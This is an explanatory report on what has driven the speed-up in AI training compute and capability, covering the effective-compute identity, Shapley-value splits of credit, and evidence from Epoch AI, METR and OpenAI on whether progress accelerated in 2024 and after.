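# What has driven the speed-up in computing and AI: human ingenuity, investment or something else

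## The question and how credit for growth is counted

Since about 2010, the computing power that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) has grown very fast, and so has the range of things that AI systems can do. By several measures, the growth has sped up. Researchers disagree about why, partly over facts such as how much chips have improved or how much companies have spent. A surprising amount of the disagreement is about arithmetic, because the likely causes multiply one another and there is more than one defensible way to divide credit among multiplied factors.

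"Progress in computing" can mean several things that need not happen together. Chips can get faster, or cheaper for the same speed. Developers can use more of them. Researchers can find methods that reach the same result with less calculation. The finished systems can also become more capable, which is what most people mean by progress in AI. A company that buys ten times as many of last year's chips can do ten times the calculation without any chip improving, and a team that finds a better training method can build a better system on the machines it already owns.

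The common measure is compute, the amount of calculation a computer does. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Price-performance is how many operations per second a dollar of hardware buys. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the example of Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for AI training. The H100 cost roughly $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about 33 billion operations a second for each dollar, and about 3 × 10²² FLOP per chip in a year of uninterrupted work.

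### How compute becomes capability

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start the parameters at more or less random values. The training program then feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. It repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of tokens.

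Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. A standard approximation, used in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 chip running at full speed would take about 200 years to do this, so developers link thousands of chips together.

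Learning to predict text is only the first stage of training, called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses. A reasoning model, for instance, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from post-training, although larger pre-training runs still help. Running a finished model also takes compute. Developers pay for training once and can then copy the parameters as often as they like, but every use of the model costs money.

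Bigger training runs improve a model in a strikingly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and compute grow. Ho and colleagues start from a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow.

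If developers raise N and D together in the best proportion, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

L = E + K / C^γ

C is training compute, and K and γ are again constants. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in C shrinks the reducible part of the error (everything above E) by the same fraction. If γ were 0.1, for illustration, each tenfold increase would remove about 21% of the remaining reducible error. At fixed prices, moving from a run costing $1,000 to one costing $10,000 would bring the same proportional improvement as moving from $10 million to $100 million. Steady improvement therefore requires exponential growth in compute, and researchers usually count compute in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten.

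Most people care more about whether a model can write working software or solve a physics problem than about its prediction error, and measuring those abilities requires tests. Two broad measures are common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the testing organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Neither measure has to improve at the same rate as prediction error. Test scores could start rising faster because the inputs grow faster or because the relationship between inputs and scores changes.

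### Fast growth and acceleration

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. It grows by 1 in the first year and by 512 in the tenth, so its curve on an ordinary graph keeps getting steeper even though the growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the same numbers form a straight line.

Acceleration means a rise in the growth rate, so the doubling time gets shorter and the line on a logarithmic graph bends upward. A constant doubling time, however short, is not acceleration. A one-off jump is a separate case because it raises the line but does not lastingly speed up growth if the slope then returns to what it was before.

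Ho and colleagues ran a test of this kind on training methods for language models. They allowed the doubling time to differ before and after a chosen cutoff year, and looked for a shorter one afterwards. The difference was pronounced with the cutoff at the start of 2017 but usually slight with the other years they tried, and they concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They also warned that they could easily have missed a smaller one with their data. This is a general problem with such tests, because detecting a change in the growth rate takes many more data points, on both sides of the change, than detecting fast growth.

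There are three separate speed-ups to explain. Training compute began to grow faster around 2010, capability scores began to climb faster in 2024, and progress inside at least one leading laboratory has quickened since October 2025. These may have different causes, and a cause that explains fast growth may not explain why growth sped up. If chips have improved at the same rate for fifteen years, that helps explain how far computing has come, but it does little to explain why progress sped up last year, unless the improvement crossed some threshold around then.

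### The effective-compute identity

Researchers compare the contributions of better methods and bigger machines by converting improvements in methods into equivalent increases in compute. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the training compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, because the older method would have needed twice as much to match it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from software progress.

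People often call all of this "algorithmic progress". An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* argues that this is probably a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better data. Strictly, the term covers only gains from better model designs and training methods.

The whole then fits in one line:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × software gain

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, sets it out in nearly these terms for the largest training run. *GATE* arrives at the same place from the cost side. If a dollar buys H raw operations, and software makes each of them worth S operations of the older kind, then an effective operation costs 1/(H × S) dollars, and dividing the budget by that cost gives the product above. (Price-performance has to mean total operations per dollar here. If a dollar always pays for the same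 length of chip time, it grows at the same rate as operations per second per dollar.)

This is an accounting identity, true by definition, so it cannot explain why any of the factors grew. It is only a way to divide credit for growth among them. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the logarithm of total growth is the sum of the logarithms of growth in spending, chips and software. Each factor's share of the credit is its portion of that sum.

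In an illustrative example, spending on the largest training run grows 3× a year, chip price-performance 1.4× and software 3×, so effective compute grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6× a year. In base-10 logarithms, that is 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.48, or about 1.10 orders of magnitude. In a second case, software growth doubles to 6× a year while spending and chip price-performance grow as before.

| Factor | Growth per year, before | Share of growth | Growth per year, after | Share of growth | Share of the acceleration |
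|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3× | 43% | 3× | 34% | 0% |
| Chips | 1.4× | 13% | 1.4× | 10% | 0% |
| Software | 3× | 43% | 6× | 56% | 100% |
| Effective compute | 12.6× | | 25.2× | | |

(The first set of shares adds up to less than 100% because of rounding.) After the change, software accounts for about 56% of growth, and spending and chips still supply the rest. But software caused all of the speed-up. Both statements are correct, and people will misunderstand each other if they confuse what drives growth with what made it faster.

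The figures are invented but plausible. In the example, spending and chips together make raw compute grow 4.2× a year, close to the 4.1× a year that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites for notable models.

Multiplying steady exponentials gives another steady exponential. So if effective compute accelerates, at least one of the three factors must have accelerated, and anyone who proposes a cause ought to be able to identify the factor it worked through. When one factor speeds up and another slows down, shares of the acceleration can exceed 100% or be negative. Suppose software growth rises from 3× to 6× a year while spending growth falls from 3× to 2×. Growth in effective compute still rises, from 12.6× to 16.8× a year, with software accounting for 241% of the acceleration and spending for minus 141%. Software's share exceeds 100% because part of its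 acceleration offset the slowdown in spending.

The equation doesn't show that better software makes every existing chip more useful at once, while better hardware helps only those who buy the new chips. *GATE* includes this difference in its model. The equation also has no separate term for data, which Davidson lists as a limitation of the framework. In practice, improvements in data are counted as software gains, along with much else, because researchers can estimate budgets and chip prices but usually have to infer the software gain from what those don't explain.

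*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster people finished professional tasks with newer language models, and attributed 56% of the time saved to training compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. It compares the 44% to the Solow residual, economists' name for the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain. Here the residual includes users' own learning as well as better models. The compute estimate was also imprecise (its p-value was about 0.31, where the usual threshold is 0.05), and any error in it carries over into the residual.

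### Sharing credit when causes multiply

Dividing the credit by logarithmic shares is a choice, even if it seems a natural one. The choice matters because causes that multiply together do not have separate effects to measure.

According to BlueSci's *You are your genes and your environment*, the psychologist Donald Hebb compared asking whether nature or nurture contributes more to a person's traits with asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle. The area depends wholly on both. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay, argued that if two men each lay bricks, counting the bricks fairly measures their contributions, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd.

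Credit is easier to divide for a change than for a total, though not all of it can be divided cleanly. If a rectangle one unit long and one unit wide doubles in length and triples in width, its area grows from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Doubling the length alone would have added 1, and tripling the width alone would have added 2. The other 2 units exist only because both changes happened.

Whether length or width gets credit for the extra 2 depends on which change we count first. If we lengthen the rectangle first, the length adds 1, and widening then takes the area from 2 to 6, adding 4. If we widen it first, the width adds 2, and lengthening then takes the area from 3 to 6, adding 3. Both calculations are correct, but an advocate for width will prefer the first and an advocate for length the second.

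The Shapley value is a rule for settling such cases. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it for games in which players gain by cooperating, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it through a random queue. Put the players in a random order, with every order equally likely. Note how much each player adds on joining those already there. The player's value is the average of that amount over all the orders. With causes in place of players, the rectangle comes out like this:

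| Order | Added by length | Added by width |
|---|---|---|
| Length first | 1 | 4 |
| Width first | 3 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 3 |

So length gets 2 of the 5 units and width gets 3, because each keeps what it would have added alone plus half of the shared 2. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) works through a formula that multiplies two variables and finds the same even split of the joint term. It also lists four properties that only this rule has in combination: the contributions add up to the total, the order of the causes makes no difference, a cause that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the contributions are linear in the outcomes.

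Those requirements are sensible for accounting, but the half-and-half split follows from the decision to treat all orders alike, not from evidence about what happened. A historian who knew that the length had changed first might reasonably divide the credit differently. In AI the factors have mostly grown at the same time, so there is seldom a historical order to follow, and treating all orders alike at least does not arbitrarily favour any one factor.

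Erdil and Besiroglu brought the method to AI in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a study of programs that recognise what is in a photograph. Their fitted formula was not linear, so they could not read each factor's contribution off its coefficients. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Shapley split gave about 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Epoch AI also describes how easily a different method can change the result. If researchers compare how much compute old and new methods need to reach a chosen score, an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant because older methods could have reached it with moderately more compute, whereas a hard target makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress because older methods might never have reached it.

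The split of credit depends on the unit used to measure the outcome. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their estimates for language models over the years from 2014 to 2023. Better pre-training methods were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew by a factor of around a million. Together, these increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute supplied 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58% (the paper puts it at slightly under two-thirds). Applying the Shapley value to raw effective compute instead splits the credit almost exactly in half, because neither factor alone gets anywhere near 22 billion and nearly the whole gain comes from combining them. Ho and colleagues themselves applied the Shapley value to a third quantity, the fall in prediction error that their formula implies between particular pairs of models,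 and gave 60% to 95% of the credit to scaling up.

The three answers describe the same period and use the same estimates. Logarithms suit effective compute best because, under the scaling law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts error by the same proportion. They also give the same shares whichever factor is counted first. But a percentage means very little without its unit and counting rule. The 22,000-fold figure also deserves care, because it extrapolates a yearly rate over most of a decade and nobody observed a gain that large in the data.

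The order problem need not arise when explaining acceleration. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a psychology textbook figure, shows groups of rectangles that differ only in length or only in width. It makes no sense to credit one rectangle's area mainly to its length, but if all the rectangles in a group have the same width, the differences in their areas are due entirely to length. In the worked example, the year before the speed-up and the year after likewise differ only in software, so any sensible rule credits software with all of the difference.

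Lewontin was suspicious of this move, and his warning applies here too. An analysis of differences is local, meaning that its result depends on how much each cause happened to vary in the cases under study. A factor that held steady gets no credit for the acceleration, even if growth would collapse without it. In the example, chips and spending get no credit, even though the software could not run without chips.

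### Causes behind the causes

Even an exact division of growth among spending, chips and software would identify only the immediate causes. It would not explain why the money was invested, who paid the engineers who improved the chips, or whether those engineers had more or fewer good ideas left to find than their predecessors. In *GATE*, investment drives all three factors. It pays for hardware directly, and research spending makes both chips and software more efficient. More capable AI then raises economic output, part of which goes back into AI. Because these causes form a loop, asking which link changed when growth sped up is much more useful than asking which came first.

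The factors can also affect one another. Some software improvements are scale-dependent innovations, methods whose advantage over older ones grows with compute. A developer who adopts one and then trains ever larger models will see the measured software gain rise each year, even if nobody invents anything further. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of what researchers have counted as steady algorithmic progress may have arisen this way. Research also depends on compute because many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and Epoch AI's essay notes that finding out which will survive takes large trial runs.

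The identity still balances in such a case, but the shares no longer correspond to causes. In the illustrative example of 3×, 1.4× and 3×, if half of the software gain (in logarithms) appeared only because training runs were getting bigger, then growth in compute caused about 78% of the total, rather than the 57% attributed to spending and chips. A forecast that software would keep improving at 3× a year after spending levelled off would then be too high.

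Better chips, more money, better algorithms and better training data therefore each correspond to a factor in the identity or to part of one. Human inventiveness could be a cause of any of them, and so could AI's own help with research. Some people go further and hold that progress now drives itself, or that it has a non-human source.

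## Whether progress has sped up

There is clear evidence that growth in training compute has sped up. It is harder to establish whether AI capability has too, because researchers have no unit of ability that is independent of the tests they choose. Test scores have risen faster, but some researchers doubt that this reflects an equal change in what AI systems can do.

### Training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the earliest from 1952, and fitted exponential trends to the results. Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled roughly every 6 months, although ordinary processors were by then improving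 more slowly. Over ten years, the old rate multiplies compute by 64 and the new one by about a million.

The estimate for the period before 2010 rests on only 19 systems, but its range of 17 to 29 months is well above the later range of 4 to 9 months. The date of the change is less certain than the change itself, because Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump and their results barely changed when they started the new period in 2012 instead of 2010.

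Shorter stretches of the record have misled people in both directions. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez, working from 15 systems, found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Lyzhov later added seven newer models and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues put the conflict down to small samples and to a group of unusually large models that companies began to train in late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These models used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of their day, and the compute behind them then doubled only about every 10 months. A single line through the years when they first appeared makes growth look explosive, and a line that begins just afterwards makes it look stalled. (Sevilla and colleagues admitted that they had picked the members of this group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards.)

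Growth has continued at about the same pace since. Epoch AI puts it at 4.4× a year for notable models since 2010. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The 4.4× rate falls within that interval, so there is no good evidence of a second acceleration. Growth in the supply of new hardware has slowed, with the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 6× in 2023 but only about 2.5× a year since 2024.

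If AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, faster growth in training compute probably wasn't the reason. The remaining explanations are faster software progress, heavier use of compute when models answer questions, or a change in how test scores reflect ability.

### How many tests become one scale

No single test can follow language models for long. Most of the benchmarks that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nearly exhausted by the time of GPT-4, and GPT-2 would have scored close to zero on most of the tests that replaced them. To compare models across such a span, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

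score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, two units better 88%, and three units better 95%. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%.

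Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model from 2022 can be compared with one from 2026 even if no test was run on both, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary, so it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, a score of 136.6 with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, a range equal to about four months of progress at recent rates.

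METR starts from human working time. It has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long each one takes them, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. Next it fits a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. If the odds of success halved with each doubling of task length, a model with a four-hour horizon would have odds of four to one, or 80%, on one-hour tasks. Real models' success rates fall more slowly, so their 50% and 80% horizons are further apart. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports horizons of about 14 hours at 50% success and about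 1 hour at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. A 14-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can safely be left alone for 14 hours.

METR's formula is nearly the same as Epoch AI's, but uses the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. A steady gain on the ECI therefore corresponds to a steady rate of doubling in the time horizon, which is why the ECI frontier looks like a straight line and the time horizon looks like an exponential curve. The test for acceleration is whether the line for the logarithm of the time horizon gets steeper.

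### The change of pace in 2024

Progress sped up in 2024 on both measures. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year up to April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warned that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The METR time horizon grew about 40% faster from October 2024.

Later estimates for the horizon vary with the period they cover. METR originally found that it doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before. Globaia, which plots METR's data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80%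 horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 7.5 months at 8 points a year and every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, so Epoch AI and METR are describing much the same change.

April 2024 is an odd date for the speed-up, because the first reasoning models came out that September. The fitting method may partly explain it. Suppose scores were rising by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then rose by 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one about five months before the jump, in April. A method that allows for a change in slope but no jump would tend to put the change there.

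The evidence for a speed-up is weaker when the standard is 80% success rather than 50%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* wrote that the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly with the first reasoning models, and then returned to its earlier slope. Todd likewise found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success but on it, or a little below, at 80%. This pattern looks more like a jump than a lasting rise in the growth rate. METR's tasks were also becoming too short to measure the newest models. Todd estimated a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6, but the longest task in METR's set took people 30 hours.

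### Eight curves on four measures

A bend can appear by chance in a short series, and a flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

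| Curve | What it would mean for the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models | Constant within each kind, with a possible jump between them |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Changes once, if the data justify a bend |
| Logarithmic acceleration | Keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
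| Power law | Keeps rising, as a fixed power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit, reaching infinity on a finite date |

The procedure imitates forecasting. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting later scores. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until the end of the series. Its main measure, chosen beforehand, was the error over the following six months. To test how sensitive the rankings were to particular data points, it also dropped single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

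Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another included only the main numbered releases from three leading laboratories. The other two were daily series of the best available score, one of which filled the gaps between records with a sloping line. Comparing the versions guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster improvement. The main conclusions held in all four.

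The study found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the results best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was 2 to 3 times steeper. But on any one measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

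This leaves open whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. If progress follows two straight lines, the acceleration ends once the leading developers have all moved to reasoning models, whereas on an exponential or hyperbolic curve it never ends. Results since the study favour a single change, at least on the ECI. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described the frontier as advancing in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen a little faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The company cautions that its own models do better on its version than on the original, so the difference is weak evidence of a further speed-up.

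The 6-point line also doesn't show how fast AI would have improved without reasoning models, because once these existed, developers had much less reason to improve non-reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers trained models more heavily by reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies let them use more compute per answer. The split between the two kinds of model shows when the pace changed, but other evidence is needed to identify the cause.

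WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these. But the series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real speed-up. If the training explanation is right, progress has sped up in the skills that developers trained for rather than in general ability.

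### Whether the scale itself bent

To say that progress has accelerated is to assume that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability. For example, a quantity that goes from 100 to 110, 120 and 130 rises steadily, but its square accelerates, rising by 2,100, then 2,300, then 2,500. Both series put the four values in the same order. If test scores show only which model is better, and not by how much, both series fit the scores equally well.

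The spacing between models on the ECI depends on the logistic function, which researchers use by convention. A different S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores just as well but space the models differently. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve but cannot put a corner in it, so the choice of function could not by itself explain a sudden speed-up. It could still explain a gradual one, and Epoch AI's study could not rule out that progress followed a gentle curve.

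METR's horizon has the advantage of being measured in working time, which means something outside the test because employers pay for it by the hour. But the length of a task depends on who does it. METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might need as little as a tenth of the time. If experts were faster by the same factor on every task, the trend line would shift but keep its slope, whereas an advantage that grows with the length of the task would change the slope as well.

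The apparent speed-up may also partly reflect changes in the tests. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onward consist of multi-step problems in mathematics and programming, which reasoning models are good at, so adding them tilts a general index toward those models' strengths. METR's task set combines software actions that take seconds with projects that take hours. A long task requires many consecutive steps to go right, so a small difference in reliability per step can produce a large difference in success. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply for this reason, steady improvement would look like a speed-up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI's formula allows for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models, but it assumes that the benchmarks all share the same S-shaped curve.

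If both measures have this flaw, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it appears. The straight line on WeirdML, a single benchmark, is equally consistent with this account and Epoch AI's.

Faulty test questions are probably a smaller problem. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) cites a review of widely used tests that found 2% to 42% of questions were invalid, depending on the test. Invalid questions cap scores, which makes progress near the top look slower than it is, while developers who tune their models to a popular leaderboard make progress look faster. Neither would cause the trend to bend in 2024 unless it became much more or less common around then.

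Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which models are compared. Todd asked in spring 2026 whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken the faster trend. Outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. Its developer, Anthropic, keeps its own version of the index, which shows the company's progress speeding up since October 2025. On that version, the model represented about six months of progress in two. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agent tasks. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale. If so, the model was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but roughly on trend for the industry's best model. Anthropic had been behind, so its progress could speed up as it caught up, even if progress at the frontier did not.

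### Prediction error at OpenAI

Progress can also be measured by the loss, or prediction error, which avoids having to choose benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI published its internal figures for models since GPT-3.5, in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test material is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training.

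The figures are for log-perplexity. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in the test material, and lower is better. Undoing the logarithm gives perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, which are usual in the field.

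| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before post-training | about 0.82 | 2.3 | 44% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

(The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate. Microsoft reported 0.819 for a model of its own on the same test and placed it in the same range.)

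Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that the measure hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. So pre-training at OpenAI improved little while benchmark scores were rising faster. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning at length raises test scores a great deal without lowering perplexity. They suggest that the acceleration of 2024 came almost entirely from work done after pre-training, and that a second one, in pre-training, began around the turn of 2026. OpenAI attributes the recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation.

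OpenAI could evidently have lowered the loss during the flat stretch by training a larger model, since GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. For most of those years, the company instead released smaller models and improved them in other ways. Some of the recent fall in loss may therefore come from a return to methods it already had.

The fall is still notable because, under the scaling law, steady exponential growth in effective compute should make the curve flatten as the loss nears its floor. If the law still holds, a steepening curve means that effective compute grew faster. Nobody knows where the floor is, but if it were 0.6, for example, a fall from 0.91 to 0.86 would remove 16% of the reducible error, and an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.71 would remove 31%.

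Part of the shape could nevertheless be an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz, who thinks an artefact unlikely but possible, also relays a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a model improved from 0.91 to 0.82 on the old tokens, but the new tokenizer produced 10% fewer of them, its score per token would still be about 0.91 and the graph would show no improvement. Such an error would make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were, but it would not explain the fall since GPT-5.3 unless the tokenizer changed again.

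The test also consists entirely of code, so it may not measure general ability well. OpenAI itself says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. By the same logic, a company could lower its model's score by training on more code, without an equal gain in other abilities. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

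Some evidence from outside the metric suggests that the change is real. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and when it moved to a model at about 0.76, it began getting major results one after another. The answers to unsolved problems cannot have been in the training data, and nobody designed the problems to suit a language model. Mowshowitz accepts the account but adds that many things were improving at once, so the lower perplexity may not have caused the jump.

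### Checkable tasks and everyday work

Epoch AI stresses that the three measures that sped up focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes these subjects ideal for reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, describes a trial in which leading agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data, and in one case they stopped with more than half the budget unspent. The evidence is limited, because there were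 only two cases and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The trial also tested ability only in 2026, so without a similar trial from 2023 it can't show how fast that ability has risen.

Naam makes a broader case from records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI agents at work. The agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure has been raised to account for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

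These gaps are a problem for anyone who reads benchmark horizons literally, but a constant gap isn't evidence for or against acceleration. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At one doubling every 129 days, progress on real work would trail the benchmark by a little under two years and would speed up whenever progress on the benchmark did. Naam's claim about growth is more relevant because it implies that the gap is widening. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

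OpenAI's own summary of the data gives a different impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months. That is no slower than METR's original trend.

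Both accounts can be true because they describe different parts of the curve. The tasks that models complete 80% of the time are short, and many failures on short tasks may come from vague instructions or broken tools, which a more capable model would rarely fix. Naam adjusts for such failures and argues that the uncertainty in the adjustment makes little difference. The 80% figure matters most to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, while the lower success rates on long tasks matter more to a researcher who can run several attempts and quickly discard the bad ones.

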